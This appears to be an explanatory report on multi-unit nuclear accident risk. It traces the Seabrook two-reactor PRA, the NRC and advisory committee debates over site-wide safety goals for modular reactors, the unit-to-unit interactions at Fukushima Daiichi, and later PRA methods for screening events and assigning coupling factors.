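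The analysts also estimated the risk of deaths outside the plant from these accidents. The two reactors tended to release radioactive material by the same route. For instance, when a plant loses all its power, the motors that close certain valves in the containment wall cannot run, so small openings are likely to stay open at both reactors. For the type of accident in which large openings stayed open, doubling the release made at least one early death about five times as likely, whereas two separate accidents would only have doubled the chance.

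The difference arises because early deaths occur only above a threshold dose, and a single release would leave many people nearby with high doses below it. When only small openings stayed open, a single release would cause early deaths only in unusual weather, and doubling the release raised the chance of high death tolls more than tenfold. Expected cancer deaths only doubled, because the analysts assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. Two-reactor accidents made up much of the risk of rare, very high early death tolls, and they dominated the risk of the largest cancer tolls, those expected less than about once in ten million site-years.

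Fleming advises readers to take the numbers "with a grain of salt" because the two-unit model was simplified and later updates for the single reactor gave a much lower core damage frequency. He also thinks the Seabrook reactors were about as independent as two reactors on one site can be, so sites with more shared equipment might have a higher share of multi-unit accidents. That is plausible, but the share also depends on what usually causes accidents there. If pipe breaks had dominated at Seabrook, the share would have been much lower. The NRC's recent study of a site with two nearly identical reactors estimated the share at about a tenth.

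### Many modules in place of one reactor

American regulators did not have to act on the Seabrook results, since their safety goals applied to each reactor separately. In *Second Status Paper on the Staff's Proposed Regulatory Structure for New Plant Licensing* (2005), Luis Reyes, the NRC's executive director for operations, defended that practice for the existing fleet. He told the commissioners that the combined risk to people nearby stayed small because no site had more than three licensed reactors and many plants met the safety goals. But up to eight small reactors might now replace a large one, so the staff had to consider whether the practice still made sense.

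The best-known proposal was the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor, a South African design cooled by helium. Its developers offered it as a package of eight 165-megawatt modules, which together produce 1,320 megawatts, about as much as one of the largest conventional reactors. Other designs were smaller. The table uses outputs from a later NRC staff list, *Potential Policy, Licensing, and Key Technical Issues for Small Modular Nuclear Reactor Designs*, although designers have since changed some of them. The third column gives the total core damage frequency of enough modules to produce 1,000 megawatts, if each module just meets the 10⁻⁴ goal. The last column gives the limit for each module if their total has to meet that goal.

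| Design | Modules per 1,000 megawatts | Total if each module is at 10⁻⁴ | Limit per module if they share 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble Bed (165 megawatts) | 6.1 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ |
| mPower (125 megawatts) | 8 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| NuScale (45 megawatts) | 22 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Toshiba 4S (10 megawatts) | 100 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |

In 2003 the NRC staff asked the Commission to require modular designs to account for the combined ("integrated") risk of all their reactors. The previous December, the NRC's advisory committee had agreed with the staff's preferred options on all seven issues in a draft of the request. In *Staff Requirements*, the Commission's secretary, Annette Vietti-Cook (2003), reported that the Commission had approved the staff's approach to enhanced safety for new designs except on integrated risk, where it wanted a fuller account of the options and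 what each would involve.

It also told the staff to look for precedents. The NRC had once permitted construction of four reactors at Shearon Harris in North Carolina, and had accepted an application for five at Palo Verde in Arizona. The staff would also need a workable definition of core damage, because the usual one was written for conventional fuel. For the Pebble Bed reactor, the advisory committee later suggested counting as core damage any accident in which the fuel exceeded 1,600°C.

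### The advisory committee divides

By April 2004 the members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) no longer agreed on everything. In the committee's *Options and Recommendations for Policy Issues Related to Licensing Non-Light Water Reactor Designs* (2004), they still agreed that the quantitative health objectives apply to a site as a whole, so analysts should calculate the risk to a neighbour by adding the contributions of every reactor and spent fuel store on the site.

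The committee wrote that the objectives were intended to apply to whole sites. Fleming thought this was the more logical reading, although he could only speculate about the Commission's intent, and the staff considered the intent unclear. In fact, the Commission had changed the objectives from a per-site to a per-plant basis in 1983 to avoid putting multi-unit sites at a disadvantage. The committee was wrong about this history, but it had a good argument for changing the policy, since the same people live near every reactor on a site.

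The members disagreed about the staff's plan for core damage frequency. As they understood it, the NRC would divide the goal for a modular plant, such as 10⁻⁴ per year, by the number of modules. Some members supported this because they regarded core damage as very undesirable even if it harmed nobody's health, and thought its likelihood should be comparable from site to site. They found it unacceptable for one site to have a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ while another, with 20 modules, had 20 × 10⁻⁵.

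Their rule would give each of the 20 modules this limit:

10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 modules = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

Modules at 10⁻⁵ would therefore miss the goal by a factor of two. Under the usual goal of 10⁻⁴ for every reactor, the same modules would meet it with a tenfold margin.

The figure of 20 × 10⁻⁵ assumes that no accident damages more than one module. If shared causes always damaged all 20 together, the site would have only 10⁻⁵ accidents per year, but each would damage 20 cores. A limit on site core damage frequency alone would therefore be easier to meet if modules failed together. Dividing the goal among the modules removes this advantage, because each module has to meet its own share whether or not the same accident damages others.

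The other members wanted the same goal for each reactor at every site. They argued that a core damage goal had always had two purposes. One was to limit the chance of an accident anywhere in the country over the plants' lifetimes, so the goal should depend on the number of reactors nationwide. The other was to balance preventing accidents against limiting their effects. Their account of the first purpose fits the staff and industry proposals of 1973 and 1981 better than it fits the committee's own choice of 10⁻⁴ in 1980.

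Suppose the country has 100 large reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year, and so expects one accident per century. Adding 20 modules at 10⁻⁵ raises the total from 0.01 to 0.0102 accidents per year, or one every 98 years, whether the modules are on one site or 20. To keep the total at 0.01 with the same limit for all 120 reactors, the NRC would need to lower that limit only to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, which the modules would easily meet.

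The two views come together if modules replace the whole fleet. Suppose each large reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and gives way to 20 modules of 50 megawatts. The country then has 2,000 modules. At 10⁻⁵ each, it would expect an accident every 50 years, and to keep to one per century each module would need:

(1 accident ÷ 100 years) ÷ 2,000 modules = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year

This is the same limit the first group would have set from the start. Under the national approach, the limit starts higher and tightens as companies build more modules, which again requires forecasting the size of the fleet. The committee's letter gave no formula for tying the goal to fleet size.

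### Practical objections to a site goal

Several of the second group's objections were about licensing. A company can obtain an early site permit before it has chosen a reactor, and the NRC certifies standard designs without reference to a site. A limit that depended on the number of modules would complicate both procedures and could rule out some sites. A company would also need a design safe enough for the largest number of modules it might install, even if it added them much later or not at all. Each module might then need a core damage frequency so low that the company could not demonstrate it convincingly with a PRA.

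These members predicted that a site goal would push companies towards large reactors with relatively high core damage frequencies. For example, one 1,000-megawatt reactor might have a frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, while 20 modules of 50 megawatts might have 10⁻⁵ each. The large reactor would meet a site limit of 10⁻⁴, but the modules would exceed it, because their frequencies add up to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Yet if each module contains a twentieth as much radioactive material, the modules' combined expected damage is equivalent to 10⁻⁵ large cores per year, a ninth of the large reactor's. Excluding the modules is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants the goal to protect health. It would have troubled the first group less, because they wanted to prevent core damage whatever its effect on health.

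The second group also thought a site goal would change the balance between preventing accidents and containing them. The usual figures allow no more than one core damage accident in a hundred to lead to a large release. If the NRC divided only the core damage figure among 20 modules, each module could have 5 × 10⁻⁶ core damage accidents and 10⁻⁶ large releases per year, so one core damage accident in five could lead to a large release. The NRC could avoid this by dividing both figures.

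Their last, weaker objection was that if every reactor met a universal limit, people near any site would already have an acceptably low chance of seeing an accident there. That may be true of a site with one reactor, but if 20 modules each just met a limit of 10⁻⁴ per year and failed independently, the site would average one core damage accident every 500 years, with an 11% chance of at least one in 60 years.

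### The staff proposal and the second letter

Reyes's paper of January 2005 took a middle position. The staff would combine the risks of modules that together replaced one large reactor. They would count core damage the same regardless of core size when judging how well a plant prevented accidents, but would consider the smaller amount of radioactive material in a small core when judging how well the plant limited the consequences.

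The staff did not pursue a goal based on the number of reactors nationwide. Reyes pointed out that it would affect existing plants, early site permits and large new reactors, whereas the Commission had asked only about modular designs. He expected that a few more large reactors on an existing site would add little risk, because new plants should be safer than old ones. But he promised to invite comments on the idea.

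On 21 July 2005, according to the NRC's list of papers, the staff sent the Commission a fuller proposal, SECY-05-0130. The NRC's *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2006) lists the proposal's three options: ignore combined risk, combine the risks of only the new reactors on a site, or combine the risks of all its reactors, old and new. The staff chose the second and proposed that the combined risk from the new reactors should not exceed the health objectives.

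For new reactors, this would have reversed the 1983 change by making all those on a site share one allowance of 0.1%. Old reactors would have kept their separate allowances, so if two of them each added 0.08% to their neighbours' risk, a company could still have built new ones that together added another 0.1%, for a total of 0.26%.

The advisory committee's chairman, Graham Wallis (2005), replied in September with *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing*. The members did not think the health objectives were enough on their own. The objectives do not limit the frequency of accidents, and whether a plant meets them depends on the weather, the number of people nearby and the emergency plans as well as on the reactor. Most members wanted core damage frequency and large release frequency to become goals in their own right. They leaned towards maximum values of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶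 per year for new designs, but were not ready to recommend them.

Members again disagreed about modules. Some wanted to apply both limits to the Pebble Bed reactor's whole package of eight, because the modules could affect one another and analysing one alone might not be meaningful. The letter noted that each module would then need a "somewhat lower" core damage frequency. If no accident damaged more than one module, the limit for each would be an eighth of 10⁻⁵, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. It would be close to 10⁻⁵ only if almost every accident damaged all or nearly all eight modules, which would itself be a safety concern.

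The others would have applied 10⁻⁵ to each module. They pointed out that a designer could make a module too small to contain enough radioactive material for a large release. However, if one cause damaged eight such modules, they could together release nearly eight times the limit. In recognition of this difficulty, the letter made the argument conditional on proper treatment of common failures and interactions between modules.

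In the letter, the committee also considered a limit on the total harm to society. It cited estimates that accidents at all American plants would cause an average of about one early death and 90 later deaths a year, compared with roughly 100,000 accidental deaths and 500,000 cancer deaths from other causes. Some members thought that existing rules on where companies could build reactors kept this harm low enough. Others wanted explicit measures of total deaths, injuries, non-fatal cancers and contaminated land, none of which the health objectives cover. The committee suggested that the staff consider adding some.

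### Old and new reactors on one site

The committee and the staff differed most clearly over sites that already had reactors. The committee said the NRC should not approve a new reactor at a site that already exceeded the health objectives. If nobody proposed to add a reactor, the NRC would not need to check whether the site met them, because the existing plants already provided the adequate protection the law required.

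Suppose an old reactor adds 0.11% to its neighbours' risk and a new one would add 0.005%. The staff would have allowed the new reactor. The committee would have refused it, although the old one would still have accounted for nearly all the risk. Refusing it makes sense if the company can build elsewhere at similar cost, because people whose risk is already above the limit then avoid a further risk, however small. It makes less sense if the new reactor would let the company retire the old one sooner.

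Two members, Dana Powers and John Sieber, dissented from the whole letter and objected especially to this rule. They wrote that their colleagues would not tolerate a single old reactor beside a new one, but would accept any number of old reactors if nobody added a new one. They also thought the rule gave no credit for experience with a site and did not account for old plants eventually closing.

More broadly, Powers and Sieber objected that the committee had turned a goal into a minimum standard. The Commission had meant the health objectives to define how safe was safe enough, and they believed that requiring new reactors to meet them went well beyond "adequate protection". They feared that such a strict requirement might stop companies from building reactors that were much safer than existing ones but fell just short of the objectives.

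The two members also doubted that anyone could do the necessary calculations. Analysts still treated fires, natural hazards and accidents during shutdown crudely, and as far as the members knew, nobody had done the full uncertainty analysis that the objectives called for. Instead of setting more numerical limits, they wanted the NRC to encourage better risk analysis, which often revealed hazards that engineers could fix with modest effort. Their doubts about the calculations were reasonable, since even the unusually broad Seabrook study covered two reactors only at full power and relied on a crude assumption for its largest contributor. But these limitations are an equally good reason to doubt that existing sites were safe enough for the NRC to ignore their combined risk.

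### Fleming's criticism

Fleming thought that both the staff and the committee had neglected accidents that damage several reactors. He wrote that most of the discussion was about how to combine the results of separate PRAs for each reactor. Those PRAs counted a neighbouring reactor's equipment as available in an accident, but almost always ignored the chance that the neighbour would need it too. The NRC had also used such PRAs to work out which core damage and release frequencies would satisfy the health objectives, so Fleming considered the link between those frequencies and the objectives valid only for accidents at one reactor.

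The Seabrook results suggest how much an analyst who simply adds the separate risks would miss in early deaths. As a rough illustration, assume that 14% of the harmful releases at each Seabrook reactor coincide with one at the other, and that a double release is five times as likely as a single one to cause an early death. Let R be the frequency of harmful releases at one reactor and p the chance that a single release causes an early death:

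Adding the two reactors: 2Rp

Counting double releases separately: 2 × 0.86Rp + 0.14R × 5p = 2.42Rp

Simple addition would therefore miss about a sixth of the accidents that cause early deaths. If the increase were tenfold instead of fivefold, it would miss more than a third. The error could be larger at a plant with eight modules, because a single accident might involve up to eight releases.

Fleming concluded that the health objectives should apply to the whole site, including old and new reactors and accidents that damage several at once. He also wanted better PRA methods and standards for such accidents. His conclusion is close to the committee's, but he rejected the idea that existing PRAs could justify treating today's reactors separately.

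Fleming's criticism applies better to the committee's first letter, which he cited, than to its second, which said in 2005 that any method for combining risks must address accidents involving several units. He was fairer to the staff than his overall verdict suggests, since he quoted their acknowledgement that an earthquake could affect several modules. The staff had mentioned this mainly to explain why the combined risk might be lower than the sum of the separate risks. That is true of the number of accidents, but at Seabrook the combined risk of early deaths was higher than the sum.

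### What the Commission decided

The Commission decided on SECY-05-0130 without choosing between these positions. The NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2005* date the decision to 14 September, a week before the committee's second letter. The Commission told the staff to prepare an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks for public comment before drafting a rule. The NRC staff later said the notice was to cover the full range of issues involved in basing reactor regulations on risk. The commissioners also wanted the staff to consider the advisory committee's comments before returning with a paper for a vote.

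The NRC published the notice on 4 May 2006, with the committee's letter attached. It asked whether to consider the combined risk of several reactors, which of the three options to choose, and whether the regulations should contain a limit. The NRC was also considering subsidiary goals of 10⁻⁵ per year for major fuel damage and 10⁻⁶ per year for releases large enough to cause early deaths. It expressed both per "plant year", without specifying whether a plant meant one module or all eight.

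The work ended in December 2007 with a feasibility study. The NRC described the study as significant research that did not represent a staff position, and left the remaining policy questions for later. In 2016 the NRC added guidance on accidents affecting several modules to the plan its staff use to review new reactors, according to its *Resolved Policy Issues*.

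## 2011: how the units at Fukushima Daiichi affected one another

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the Pacific coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant were operating at the time, and their cores melted within days. Yang (2018), in *Multi-unit risk assessment of nuclear power plants*, calls this the first time that severe accidents occurred simultaneously at several reactors on one site. Depending on the measure, the disaster counts as one accident or three damaged cores.

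### One earthquake and one flood

Units 1 to 4 stood together, with Units 5 and 6 on higher ground to the north. Unit 4 was shut down for maintenance with all its fuel in a storage pool. Units 5 and 6 were also shut down, but had fuel in their cores. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), which draws on the Japanese investigations, describes what happened at each unit.

The earthquake cut off grid power to the whole site. Twelve emergency diesel generators started, while a thirteenth was out of service. Fifty minutes later, a tsunami that reached a height of 14 to 15 metres on shore came over a barrier designed for 5.5 metres. It wrecked the seawater pumps at all six units, so the nine running generators cooled by seawater could not keep running.

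The other three generators were air-cooled. The two belonging to Units 2 and 4 stayed dry, but their electrical panels flooded in the basement of the building they shared. Only Unit 6's air-cooled generator, in a separate building on higher ground, kept supplying power. Units 1 to 5 had lost all alternating-current power, a condition called station blackout. Units 1, 2 and 4 soon lost battery power too, and with it most of their instruments.

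The Seabrook analysts assumed that similar components all fail together in an earthquake. In this flood, the same assumption would have been right for 11 of the 12 running generators. The survival of the other generator mattered a great deal to Units 5 and 6, and it depended on details such as the type of cooling and the floor where engineers had put the panels.

### Explosions, radiation and hydrogen

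The cores melted at different times. The IAEA estimates that serious damage began 4 to 5 hours after shutdown at Unit 1, 40 to 50 hours after at Unit 3, and 70 to 80 hours after at Unit 2. The flood alone explains the damage at Unit 1, since no other unit had released anything by then. By the time the other two cores were in danger, the accident at Unit 1 was making it harder to prevent damage to them.

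Unit 2 had the best chance, because a steam-driven pump kept water flowing into its core for almost three days. By 15:30 on 12 March, workers had connected mobile power supplies to Units 1 and 2 through an undamaged panel in Unit 2. Six minutes later, the Unit 1 reactor building exploded, probably because hydrogen had escaped from the overheated core. The explosion injured workers, scattered radioactive rubble, and damaged both the new cables and the hoses that workers had just laid to pump seawater into Unit 1. Crews left the area around Units 1 to 4 and returned about an hour and a half later.

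The next day, staff prepared a path to vent Unit 2's containment while radiation in the building was still fairly low. On 14 March the Unit 3 building exploded, and a valve on that path closed and staff could not reopen it. About two hours later, they found signs that Unit 2's pump had failed. They could not relieve the pressure in the containment, and the core melted. Unit 2 might have avoided a meltdown if it had been the only reactor on the site, although its crew would still have had to restore power and cooling to a flooded plant.

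Radiation also spread through rooms that units shared. Each pair of units had one control room. When radiation rose on the Unit 1 side of the room shared by Units 1 and 2, Unit 1's crew moved to the Unit 2 side. Unit 3's crew later had to move to the Unit 4 side of their control room.

Early on 15 March an explosion destroyed much of the upper part of the Unit 4 building, although the reactor contained no fuel. Unit 4 shared an exhaust stack with Unit 3, and radioactive material in Unit 4's air filters suggests that gas had flowed into the building from Unit 3 through the connecting pipes. The IAEA considers that this flow could have carried enough hydrogen to cause the explosion. Unit 4's storage pool held 1,331 spent fuel assemblies, but they stayed under water, and later inspections found them still in place in their racks.

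Staff at first thought the noise might have come from Unit 2, where a pressure reading had dropped sharply. It came from an explosion at Unit 4, whose reactor held no fuel. Hydrogen from Unit 3 had probably caused it. Fearing a large release from Unit 2, the site superintendent told everyone not needed for essential work to go somewhere safe from radiation. About 650 people left for the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, and only 50 to 70 stayed to look after all six units.

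### Competition for water and attention

With the normal pumps out of action, crews used fire engines to inject water into the reactors. When fresh water ran out, they drew on a pit beside Unit 3 where seawater from the tsunami had collected. The pit supplied Unit 1 from the evening of 12 March, and Unit 3 as well from the next afternoon. At 01:10 on 14 March the water level fell so low that both supplies stopped. Staff saved the remaining water for Unit 3, which received water again two hours later, and did not resume injection at Unit 1 until they could refill the pit.

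Crews had refilled the water pit and were about to resume pumping to Unit 1 when the Unit 3 building exploded, damaging the fire engines and hoses around the pit. Unit 1 went 18 hours without water in all. That night, crews stopped pumping to Unit 3 for more than five hours to supply Unit 2.

One superintendent directed the response for the whole site, with a shift supervisor for each pair of units. On the first evening, the instruments at Units 1 and 2 were not working. Staff assumed that Unit 2 had lost its cooling and predicted that its core would be uncovered by about 21:40, and the government ordered everyone within 3 kilometres to leave. In fact, Unit 2's pump was working and Unit 1's core was overheating. The superintendent gave priority to venting Unit 1 only after a team confirmed at 02:55 the next morning that Unit 2's pump was working.

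Unit 1 was still the main concern on 13 March when Unit 3's operators shut off their last working injection system, fearing it was about to break. They expected to switch to a fire pump, but could not open the valves needed to lower the reactor's pressure enough for the pump to work. The core went without cooling for about seven hours. Members of the site's emergency team had agreed to shut off the system, but nobody had told the superintendent. Handling three emergencies at once may have contributed to this lapse, although it could also have happened at a plant with one reactor. Yang notes that the site had no framework for managing accidents at several units.

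### The generator that Units 5 and 6 shared

Nearly a decade earlier, TEPCO had installed lines that let each pair of units share emergency power. These could not help Units 1 to 4, because both units in each pair had lost their supply and no line connected them to Unit 6. But Unit 5 could use Unit 6's surviving generator. Workers made the connection at 08:13 on 12 March, more than 16 hours after the blackout began, then ran temporary cables around flooded switchboards to individual pumps. Water began to flow into Unit 5's core at 05:30 on 14 March. Units 5 and 6 both cooled to below 100°C on 20 March.

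This is good evidence that a shared generator can help, but weaker evidence that one could save a reactor that had been running at full power. Unit 5 had been shut down since early January and Unit 6 since the previous August, so their fuel was producing relatively little heat. Unit 5 could go two and a half days without added water, but serious damage to Unit 1's core was under way within about five hours, so a connection that took 16 hours would have come far too late.

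### The same disaster at other sites

The earthquake and tsunami affected 15 reactors at five sites. The table shows the other four.

| Site | Reactors | Grid connections lost in the earthquake | Effect of the tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higashidori | 1 | All 3 | No reported damage |
| Onagawa | 3 | 4 of 5 | Flooding shut down two generators at one reactor |
| Fukushima Daini | 4 | 2 of the 3 in service | Three reactors lost seawater cooling |
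| Tokai Daini | 1 | All 3 | Flooding disabled one of three generators |

No core melted at these sites, but some margins were narrow. The ground at Onagawa sank a metre in the earthquake, to 13.8 metres above the sea, and the tsunami reached 13 metres. At Tokai Daini, one of the two pump bays by the shore had been made watertight and stayed dry, but the other flooded.

Of the other nuclear plants hit by the tsunami, TEPCO's Fukushima Daini was in the most danger. One grid connection survived there, so its crews still had power and instruments. They laid about 9 kilometres of temporary cable, replaced damaged pump motors and cooled all four reactors to below 100°C by the morning of 15 March.

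An analyst who treated the five sites as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of all five losing grid connections on the same afternoon. The sites also drew on the same outside help. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a TEPCO plant outside the affected area, provided pump motors for Daini and a fire engine for Daiichi, and mobile power trucks went to both. If the disaster had also reached Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its staff might have needed that equipment.

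### What a PRA of one reactor leaves out

Before the accident, TEPCO's PRAs gave core damage frequencies of about 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year at full power for its two Fukushima plants, according to the National Research Council. The analysts left out earthquakes, tsunamis and other external events, so they did not estimate the frequency of an accident like this one. They considered station blackouts, but studied each unit separately and assumed that a neighbouring unit could supply power.

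That assumption can make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neighbour fails to provide power in 1% of blackouts that begin inside one unit, but in 90% of those that a flood causes at both. If a tenth of blackouts come from floods, the overall chance of failure is:

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.099

This is about ten times the 1% that an analyst who ignored floods would use.

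Japanese industry representatives told the council that their plants did not typically share systems, but some of the most important connections at Fukushima Daiichi were things an engineer might not list as shared safety systems, such as the exhaust stack, the control rooms and a flooded basement. The table sorts the interactions by type and shows how analysts who study one reactor usually treat them.

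| Type of interaction | Example in 2011 | Usual treatment in a single-unit PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | The tsunami disabled pumps at all six units | Analysts may include the cause, but count only the damage to one reactor |
| Shared equipment | Unit 5 used Unit 6's generator | They count the neighbour's equipment as available, but leave out the chance that the neighbour needs it |
| Spread from unit to unit | Hydrogen flowed from Unit 3 to Unit 4 | They mostly leave it out |
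| Shared people | One superintendent directed work at six units | They assume that staff can concentrate on one reactor |

Analysts can easily miss how an accident spreads between units, because much of the spread happens after their analysis normally ends. Higo and Miura (2026), who work at a Japanese electricity industry research institute, explain in *Sequential Uncertainty Modeling for Unfolding Phenomena (SUM-UP) method* that a conventional Level 2 PRA follows an accident until the reactor's own containment fails. It therefore does not cover debris from a later explosion that cuts a neighbouring reactor's hoses. Higo and Miura write that analysts still lack established methods for such events, and they doubt that every one is important enough to justify a detailed study.

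### How regulators first responded

Within weeks of the accident, the NRC set up a task force of senior staff. Its July report, *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues 2011), concluded that a similar sequence of events was "unlikely to occur in the United States" and that reactors could keep running. The task force based this on US regulations and, more importantly, on what US plants could do in an emergency. It had no set of multi-unit risk estimates to draw on. The conclusion was a reasonable basis for not closing plants immediately, but it did not show how often American reactors would fail together.

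The task force nevertheless made 12 recommendations, and wrote that emergency plans had to cover accidents at several units. The NRC was already finishing a rule that would make operators check whether staff on duty had too many emergency tasks. The task force wanted operators to check this for such accidents too, since a natural disaster could stop extra staff from reaching the plant. It also advised the NRC to order training exercises for accidents at several units, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear safety review* reported.

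By 2012 the NRC had issued orders and requests for information intended to give plants more equipment, better procedures and enough emergency staff for accidents affecting several units at once. Operators had inspected their protection against earthquakes and floods, and were re-evaluating those hazards. The NRC expected these measures to reduce multi-unit risk, but did not estimate the risk or the reduction.

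Some of the emergency planning for several units had to wait until staff with the right skills were available, according to an NRC list of the recommendations. The agency left further planning questions and the control of hydrogen in buildings outside the containment for long-term evaluation. The early measures therefore dealt mainly with shared causes, equipment and people, and less with the kind of spread between units that wrecked Unit 4.

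The NRC was also considering whether to treat core damage at several units as a generic safety issue, a category for problems that may affect many plants. The proposal predated the accident, which happened while a panel was screening it. According to Yang, the risk was low even in a deliberately pessimistic evaluation, and the panel decided that interim regulatory action was not warranted. It recommended dropping the issue from the generic issues programme, partly because the NRC would need years to develop the tools to measure the risk fully.

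A pessimistic estimate can justify waiting if it includes all the important interactions, but that is hard to confirm without the missing tools. Yang adds that the decision reflected conditions in the United States, where most sites have no more than two reactors and many are in thinly populated areas. It would be harder to justify for Kori in South Korea. Yang counts eight units there, and the population around South Korean nuclear sites is much denser.

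## From 2012: how a multi-unit risk assessment is done

Since the Fukushima accident, analysts in several countries have developed the tools for measuring multi-unit risk that the NRC lacked, mostly by extending the PRAs that operators already had for single reactors. In September 2011 the Commission told its staff to carry out a Level 3 PRA of a whole two-reactor site. The IAEA started work on multi-unit methods in 2012 and set out a general approach in 2019 in *Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units*. In 2021 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published a framework for using multi-unit results in safety decisions. In 2023 the IAEA published more detailed instructions, after a working group had tried them on a model of a four-reactor site. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025)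 describes how the NRC staff adapted this guidance for their own study.

### Sources and operating states

An analyst starts by listing everything on the site that could release radioactive material: reactors, spent fuel pools, dry storage casks and any other facilities. The pools matter because a pool sometimes holds three or more times as much radioactive material as a reactor core (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2017, *Holistic Approach to Multi-Unit Site Risk Assessment*). At a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, the pool is also outside the containment.

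Analysts next decide which combinations of operating states to model. A reactor may be at full power, refuelling or in one of several other shutdown states, which differ in how much heat the fuel produces and which equipment is out for maintenance. If each reactor had ten possible states, two reactors would have 100 combinations and nine would have a billion. For a Korean site with nine reactors, analysts picked five representative combinations from past and planned maintenance schedules. The NRC staff calculated multi-unit core damage only for accidents that begin with both reactors at power.

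The IAEA does not expect the site study to cover more hazards or operating states than the single-reactor PRAs it is based on. This keeps the work manageable, but it also means that if the PRA for one reactor has a gap, such as leaving out earthquakes during refuelling, the site study will have the same gap.

### Screening the initiating events

A single-reactor PRA already has a list of initiating events, and many of them, such as a broken pipe, concern only that reactor. Cooper and Kuritzky give the test that the NRC staff used to shorten the list. Analysts may leave out an event if all three of these statements are true:

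1. The event does not immediately shut down both reactors.
2. The event does not immediately shut down one reactor and leave the other in a degraded condition that will eventually force it to shut down.
3. The event does not leave both reactors in a degraded condition that will eventually force them to shut down.

At the NRC's two-reactor site, this left losses of grid power, loss of service water, earthquakes, high winds and some fires.

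Some events can affect either one reactor or both. For example, a loss of grid power may start with a fault in one reactor's own equipment or with a storm that blacks out the region. Analysts therefore need one frequency for the event at a given reactor and another for the event at both together.

The IAEA also lets analysts drop events that contribute less than 0.1% of a reactor's core damage frequency (L). Suppose a tenth of the accidents at one reactor also damage its neighbour, so the multi-unit core damage frequency is about 0.1L. An event that contributes 0.001L could then add at most 1% to the multi-unit figure, even if it always damaged both reactors. The rule is less safe where reactors are more independent. If only a hundredth of accidents damage the neighbour, one omitted event could add 10%, and a dozen such events could more than double the total. The IAEA tells analysts to check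 the cut-off once they have a result, but its own case study includes no estimate of the risk screened out.

These tests identify only events that directly disturb both reactors. An analyst may exclude a broken pipe at one reactor, even though the resulting meltdown could cause an explosion that disables the reactor next door. In *A methodology for preliminary probabilistic multi-unit risk assessment*, Tyrväinen, Björkman and colleagues advise analysts to evaluate such cases separately. They expect most to be too rare to matter, but give no rule for deciding which ones are.

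### Finding the dependencies

The NRC staff then looked for other ways the two reactors depended on each other. The table lists the categories they used, with an example of each.

| Dependency | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared resources | A switchyard, or a water supply for extreme emergencies |
| Shared or connected systems | Portable pumps, or auxiliary buildings that connect |
| Identical components | Feedwater pumps of the same type at both reactors |
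| Proximity | A fire in an area that both reactors use |
| People and organisation | The same training, procedures and technical support centre |
| Spread between reactors | An explosion at one reactor that damages equipment at the other |
| Correlated hazards | An earthquake that breaks the same structure at both reactors |

A single-reactor PRA can miss common-cause failures that span reactors. Each reactor had one feedwater pump driven by a steam turbine, so its model contained no common-cause failure for that type of pump. But the site had two identical pumps that could fail for the same reason. This was the only new common-cause group that the NRC staff identified, since the single-reactor models already included the others.

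The IAEA says analysts can generally ignore common-cause failures between reactors of different types or ages. But they should check first, because such reactors may still have generators from the same manufacturer.

A good shared procedure helps both crews, but a mistake in it could mislead both. EPRI's guidance allows for either effect, but Cooper and Kuritzky write that analysts generally expect common practices to help. That expectation is reasonable for accidents that the procedures cover, but less so for an accident like Fukushima's, in which crews had to improvise.

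Tyrväinen and colleagues suggest ranking dependencies by how much other equipment remains if the shared item fails. A shared water intake with no backup is "very important", while a shared fire-water system with several alternatives is "less important". They advise analysts to recheck the later calculation if a high-ranking dependency contributes little to its result.

### Assigning coupling factors

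Each dependency then needs a coupling factor, the assumed chance that a failure at one reactor also occurs at the other. The NRC staff used these values:

| Failure at the first reactor | Coupling factor |
|---|---|
| Most common-cause failures, including those of diesel generators | 0.2 |
| Common-cause failures in very large groups, such as service water pumps | 1.0 |
| Failure to recover grid power | 1.0 |
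| Certain operator errors after a loss of service water | 0.1 |
| Earthquake damage that is enough by itself to cause core damage | 1.0 |
| Earthquake damage combined with an unrelated failure | 0.1, or 0.01 for some of the strongest earthquakes |

Recovery of grid power has a factor of 1.0 because both reactors rely on the same grid. Many of the other values are judgements. For earthquakes, the leader of that part of the study reviewed the combinations of failures and assigned the factors, using general rules and experience.

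### Calculating the multi-unit frequency

The NRC staff worked from cutsets to avoid building a full model of both reactors. A cutset is a minimal combination of events that causes core damage, so if any one of them did not happen, the core would not be damaged. In the first example of a PRA calculation, the cutset was a loss of grid power, the failure of all the diesel generators and the crew's failure to restore power in time.

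For each cutset i, the staff calculated how often it would lead to core damage at both reactors:

Mᵢ = Lᵢ × (I₂ ÷ I₁) × (C + P − CP)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Mᵢ | Frequency of core damage at both reactors from this cutset | To be found |
| Lᵢ | Frequency of core damage at one reactor from this cutset | 10⁻⁶ per year |
| I₁ | Frequency of the initiating event at one reactor | 0.02 per year |
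| I₂ | Frequency of the initiating event at both reactors together | 0.01 per year |
| C | Coupling factor for the cutset | 0.2 |
| P | Chance that the initiating event leads to core damage at one reactor, by any cutset | 10⁻⁴ |

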